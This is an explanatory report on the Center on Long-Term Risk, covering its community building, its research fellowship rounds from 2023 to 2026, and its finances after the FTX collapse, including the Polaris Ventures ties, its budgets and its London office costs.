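CLR described the growth of its community in 2022 as "modest", as it had its progress the year before. Growth was modest partly because CLR is careful about how it discusses s-risks in public, so it chose to rely mostly on calls, small courses and personal contacts, which reach few people and take a lot of staff time. It also had too few staff to organise everything it wanted to. CLR expected growth to stagnate unless it reached more people within effective altruism, for instance through talks, podcasts and online articles. It also hoped to write reading lists and a career guide, which would stay useful with little further work.

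The staff shortage worsened in 2023. Clifton called progress "slow" and explained that the community-building staff had left and that uncertain funding had kept CLR from hiring a new Community Manager straight away. CLR still ran its two main programmes, and the introductory course was larger than before, but the organisation did not expand as much as it had hoped.

Winston Oswald-Drummond started as Community Manager at the end of 2023. Besides keeping the existing events going, Oswald-Drummond was to find out what most limited the amount of good work on s-risks and propose a strategy for dealing with it. In the meantime, CLR planned to continue the fellowships and calls and to give talks and workshops at conferences.

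CLR did redesign its introductory programmes, announcing in November 2024 that a basic course and a set of more advanced seminars would replace the intro fellowship (*Announcing the CLR Foundations Course and CLR S-Risk Seminars*). But the staffing problem came back. Cook (2025), in *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, reported that departures in 2024 and 2025 had "significantly affected" community building, and that CLR had again given most of it low priority. CLR planned to hire a Community Coordinator in 2026.

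### The fellowship since 2023

The 2024 round resembled the earlier ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Summer Research Fellowship 2024* (2024) offered six to twelve places paying £4,000 a month, in either London or Berkeley, because CLR was considering moving much of its work to California. Taylor was now one of the mentors and wanted to supervise tests for beliefs and behaviour that make language models more prone to conflict.

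The fellowship changed more in 2025, when it turned to empirical AI safety. The Center on Long-Term Risk wanted fellows to study how language models acquire harmful personalities, how they behave in long interactions with rivals, and whether AI assistants could help with strategic research. It preferred people who could program and were seriously considering a move into s-risk research, including those who knew little about CLR. To attract them, it shortened the first application form, which could now take as little as five minutes to complete. It asked applicants who passed this stage to answer longer questions and complete a paid research test of about eight hours. Fellows' pay rose to £4,925 a month.

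CLR had few mentors that year and planned to take only two to four fellows. It received a record number of applications and chose four. One of them, Daniel Tan, began the work that became inoculation prompting, a way of steering what a model learns from its training data. He then joined CLR as a researcher. Taylor left in August 2025, and by the end of that year Niels Warncke, another former fellow, was leading the empirical research.

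The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* (2026) advertised a round focused on malicious traits in AI personas, such as spitefulness and sadism. The round was also open to work on SPIs and, for at most one fellow, s-risk macrostrategy. Eight fellows started in June, according to the Center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), which lists six under personas and one under macrostrategy. The eighth, Ching Lam Choi, chose SPIs, with Sauerberg from the 2022 cohort as mentor.

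## What happened to its funding after FTX collapsed?

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. Its philanthropic Future Fund had become a major source of money for work on the long-term future. The FTX Future Fund (2022) reported in June that it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million since launching in February. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, who ran the fund, resigned on 10 November. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, quoted their regret that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Open Philanthropy announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it would pause most of its funding for long-term causes, but would honour existing commitments and still consider urgent requests.

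### The December 2022 appeal

CLR published its annual appeal a few weeks later. The Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that it had a short-term funding shortfall because of "recent events", which it did not name. It had cut its original budget for 2023 by 30 per cent, and its staff had volunteered for pay cuts. With these and other savings, it had enough money to operate for six months. It set three fundraising goals:

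| Goal | Amount | Runway | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | $750,000 | 9 months | Time to seek a grant from a large institutional funder |
| Main | $2,170,000 | 12 months | Reversing some of the budget cuts |
| Stretch | $3,180,000 | 15 months | A slightly larger team |

The minimal goal equals $250,000 for each extra month of funding. At that rate, the six months of funding CLR already had came to about $1.5 million. Adding the main goal brings the total to $3.67 million, or about $306,000 a month for a year, so reaching the main goal would have reversed roughly half of the 30 per cent cut. This is an estimate, because CLR did not publish how it calculated its goals.

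A reader asked whether a $1,000 donation would be wasted if CLR missed its targets. CLR replied that it might have to shrink if it missed even the minimal goal, but that the donation would still help. It said a donation could be wasted only if CLR became insolvent in the short term, which it thought very unlikely.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fundraiser 2022* (2022) lists 19 gifts totaling $1,051,030, €387,000, 56,500 Swiss francs and £13.13. Together they were worth about $1.5 million at the exchange rates of the time, which was twice the minimal goal but about $650,000 short of the main one. The missing $650,000 would have paid for about six more months on the reduced budget.

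Two anonymous gifts, of $1 million and €387,000, made up more than 90% of the total CLR raised. The rest came to little more than $100,000. Because the donors are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell whether they were new or existing funders.

### Did FTX cause the shortfall?

The appeal does not name FTX, but "recent events" most likely refers to its collapse. CLR was writing about a month later, for a forum whose readers were mostly discussing the collapse, and it expected them to understand the phrase. On its *Transparency* page, CLR attributes its smaller 2023 budget only to "a funding shortfall".

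It is also unclear how the collapse might have affected CLR. CLR may have had a Future Fund grant, or been expecting one. It does not appear among the example grants in the summary of the FTX Future Fund's June update, but those are a small selection of 262 grants, and the fund continued to make grants after June. CLR could also have suffered indirectly, because Open Philanthropy's pause made it harder to find the institutional grant CLR hoped for. This would help explain why CLR called its medium-term funding hard to predict.

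The best-documented link between CLR and FTX is Polaris Ventures, a Swiss foundation that funded CLR. Ruairi Donnelly, who co-founded Polaris and had been FTX's chief of staff, chaired CLR's board when FTX collapsed.

### Polaris Ventures and Ruairi Donnelly

In February 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Polaris had profited from FTX's digital token, FTT. American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices* summarises the report. Donnelly was an early employee of Alameda Research, a trading firm closely tied to FTX, and became FTX's chief of staff when the exchange opened in 2019. FTX let early employees buy FTT at 5 cents each, weeks before public trading opened at $1. Donnelly asked to receive $562,000 of his salary as FTT, about 11.2 million tokens, and had FTX send them to Polaris as a grant.

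At the opening price, those tokens were worth about $11.2 million, or twenty times the salary Donnelly had given up. Polaris made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020, while Donnelly was still working at FTX.

According to the cryptocurrency news site CryptoPotato, citing the Journal's report, most of Polaris's wealth came from Donnelly's tokens, and about $30 million of its $150 million was stuck on FTX. Donnelly was trying to sell the rights to the frozen account for cents on the dollar. He had left FTX and Alameda in 2020 to focus on Polaris, which then began investing in AI companies, including Anthropic.

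Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, told the Journal that his client had done nothing wrong and that nobody had accused him of misconduct. Halperin's law firm, Mintz, quotes him in *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices* as saying that the tokens "were not FTX's funds" but Donnelly's unpaid wages. Halperin added that Donnelly had intended to give away part of his income since joining Alameda in 2017. Ownership of the tokens matters because administrators of a bankrupt company can sometimes recover gifts it made with its own money. In the published parts of his reply, Halperin does not dispute the price of the tokens or Polaris's profits.

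The American Bankruptcy Institute's version of the headline has "Insider Token Prices", while Mintz's has "Employee Token Prices". The Journal may have changed its headline after publication, but neither page mentions a correction.

None of this shows that Polaris's losses caused CLR's shortfall, and neither CLR nor these summaries of the Journal's report makes that connection. Polaris still had about $120 million outside FTX, roughly fifty times what CLR planned to spend in 2023. But it might have been short of cash, because some of its wealth was in assets that are hard to sell quickly. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, titled with Polaris's present name, lists shares from two early Anthropic funding rounds among the foundation's past investments.

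Donnelly resigned from CLR's board on 3 July 2023, about five months after the Journal's report. CLR did not give a reason in its accounts. Donnelly, a co-founder of CLR's funder Polaris, had until then chaired the board, which was responsible for CLR's finances. CLR says it follows a conflict of interest policy in all its decisions, but does not describe how it applied the policy to Polaris.

### An expensive new office

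Part of CLR's cash problem came from improving its London premises, not from FTX. In its first accounting period, from July 2021 to December 2022, CLR's income exceeded its recorded spending by £1.65 million. In that period it also paid £607,975 for equipment and building improvements, nearly all of it for work on the premises. Accountants spread such costs over several years, so most of this money had left the bank but did not yet count as spending.

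At the end of 2022 CLR had £914,356 in cash. About £688,000 of this was left after accounting for its debts and the money reserved for CLR Fund grants, enough to cover four to five months of its planned core spending in 2023. Others owed CLR another £252,000, which would extend this to about six months. If CLR had not improved its premises, it could have had enough for several more months.

The office also explains an apparent contradiction in CLR's budgets. Core spending, which excludes the CLR Fund, fell by only 6 per cent between the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Budget* for 2022 and its *Budget* for 2023:

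| Core budget | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | £1,068,070 | £718,366 | −£349,704 |
| National insurance and pensions | £204,903 | £90,170 | −£114,733 |
| Travel and accommodation | £104,300 | £25,000 | −£79,300 |
| Rent | £171,544 | £365,000 | +£193,456 |
| Energy, cleaning and maintenance | £36,045 | £110,000 | +£73,955 |
| Depreciation | £27,000 | £157,500 | +£130,500 |
| Everything else | £333,692 | £360,487 | +£26,795 |
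| Total | £1,945,554 | £1,826,523 | −£119,031 |

CLR cut planned salaries by a third and its contributions to staff pensions by more than 90%. It also removed its budgets for events and outside research contractors. But office costs cancelled most of these savings, as rent more than doubled and depreciation, the yearly share of earlier spending on buildings and equipment, rose almost sixfold. CLR also set aside £56,100 for computing and paid online workers, which it had not budgeted for in 2022.

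A 6 per cent reduction is compatible with the 30 per cent cut that CLR announced, because the 30 per cent was measured against its original plan for 2023. If the final core budget was 70 per cent of that plan, CLR had meant to spend about £2.6 million, a third more than its 2022 budget. CLR has not published the original plan, but it wrote in the appeal that it had intended to expand its community building. So the cut mostly cancelled planned growth, although some staff did take lower pay.

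Both budgets leave out what the Effective Altruism Foundation expected to spend on CLR's behalf. If the foundation planned to spend much less in 2023, CLR's total budget fell by more than 6 per cent. That may be why CLR describes its 2023 budget as "significantly smaller" than the one for 2022.

### How CLR recovered in 2023

The audited accounts for 2023 show much stronger finances than the appeal had led donors to expect. The Center on Long-Term Risk received £3.04 million and spent £2.01 million, leaving a surplus of £1.04 million. Its cash rose from £0.91 million to £2.07 million.

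CLR achieved this despite spending £937,419 on salaries, national insurance and pensions, about 16 per cent more than the £808,536 it had budgeted. It may have restored some pay once money arrived, or hired people it had not budgeted for. It saved money on grants, spending £34,004 of a planned £155,000.

One grant probably closed much of the gap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) recommends $1,327,000 in general support for CLR, the fourth-largest sum in that round. The funders were Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies. CLR had hoped to win this sort of institutional grant in the first half of 2023, and the money would have covered about five months at $250,000 a month.

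Each of the round's six recommenders specified how valuable additional money would be to each applicant, and a program went through the recommenders in turn, allocating money according to each one's priorities. The recommenders discussed the results and revised their inputs, while the funders decided how far to defer to each recommender and could adjust the final amounts. The method favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, even if others are not.

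One recommender was Daniel Kokotajlo, a lead researcher at CLR until 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did not publish individual ratings in its announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether he assessed CLR or how much his opinion mattered. The recommendation is therefore weak evidence of what independent judges thought of CLR's work. The Fund warned that some grants might not go ahead for practical reasons, but CLR now lists it as a funder.

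### How much CLR depended on related parties

CLR relied heavily on donors with close ties to it. Charities must disclose transactions with "related parties", meaning people or organisations close enough to influence them, such as trustees or bodies that trustees control.

| | July 2021 to December 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted donations and grants | £3,256,238 | £2,991,074 |
| From related parties | £2,731,439 | £1,631,234 |
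| Share from related parties | 84% | 55% |

"Unrestricted" means CLR could spend the money as it chose. In its accounts, CLR does not name the related parties that gave the money. Polaris may well have been one while Donnelly chaired the board. The Effective Altruism Foundation may have been another, because CLR reports a transfer of office equipment from it in the same note. The foundation also passed on other people's gifts, including those from the December 2022 appeal, so readers cannot tell from the percentages how much CLR depended on any single donor.

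Unrestricted income from sources other than related parties rose from about £0.5 million in the first period to £1.4 million in 2023, although the second period was six months shorter. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant arrived in full that year, it made up about three-quarters of that income. CLR became less dependent on related parties but still relied on a few large donors. Direct donations to the UK charity totalled £8,904.

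### A second appeal, for growth

In December 2023 Clifton asked donors for another $770,000, almost the same as the previous year's minimal goal. This time CLR needed the money to reach its target budget for 2024, which would let it hire more researchers, take more summer fellows and run experiments that needed more computing power. Clifton did not mention any threat to existing work.

CLR's reserves support this reading. Its policy was to keep at least three months' operating costs in its own bank accounts, which it put at about £532,000 for 2024. It also wanted at least six months' costs, or £1.41 million, including money that others owed it or held for it, and hoped to raise this to twelve months, or £2.82 million. At the end of 2023, it had about £1.9 million in the bank after subtracting debts and restricted funds, which was above both minimums but below the twelve-month goal.

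The twelve-month target of £2.82 million also shows how much CLR wanted to grow, since it is about 40 per cent more than CLR spent in 2023. However, CLR does not explain how it calculated the target, so some of the difference may come from costs that partner organisations paid.

The target budget did not include an office in the San Francisco Bay Area, where CLR was considering moving some of its staff to be closer to other AI researchers. Clifton planned to decide whether to do so in the first quarter of 2024 and raise the money for an office separately.

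### Leaving the London office

CLR gave notice that it would leave its London office at the end of 2024, about two years after paying for the improvements. It did not explain the decision in its accounts. The possible move to California may have contributed, but the cost of the office would have been enough reason to leave. Rent, energy, cleaning, maintenance and depreciation of the improvements together took up a third of the core budget for 2023. At the end of that year, CLR still had to pay £417,047 under the lease.

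The decision also reduced the surplus for 2023. CLR had been spreading the cost of the improvements over four years, but they would be worth nothing to it once it left. It therefore recorded an impairment charge of £139,717 on top of the normal yearly charge of £140,015, leaving the improvements valued at £256,822 in its accounts. It planned to write off the rest in 2024. CLR had already paid for the work, so the impairment used no more cash. Without the impairment charge, the surplus would have been almost £1.18 million.

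### Who funds CLR now

In October 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk listed Macroscopic Ventures, Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland among its institutional funders. It also receives money from individual donors. The center does not give dates or amounts, so the list does not show which funders supported it during the shortfall.

Polaris survived losing access to its FTX account, has been renamed Macroscopic Ventures, and gave away around $30 million in 2025, according to the EA Forum. Open Philanthropy has become Coefficient Giving. The Effective Altruism Foundation, which collected the donations from the 2022 appeal, stopped operating in 2025.
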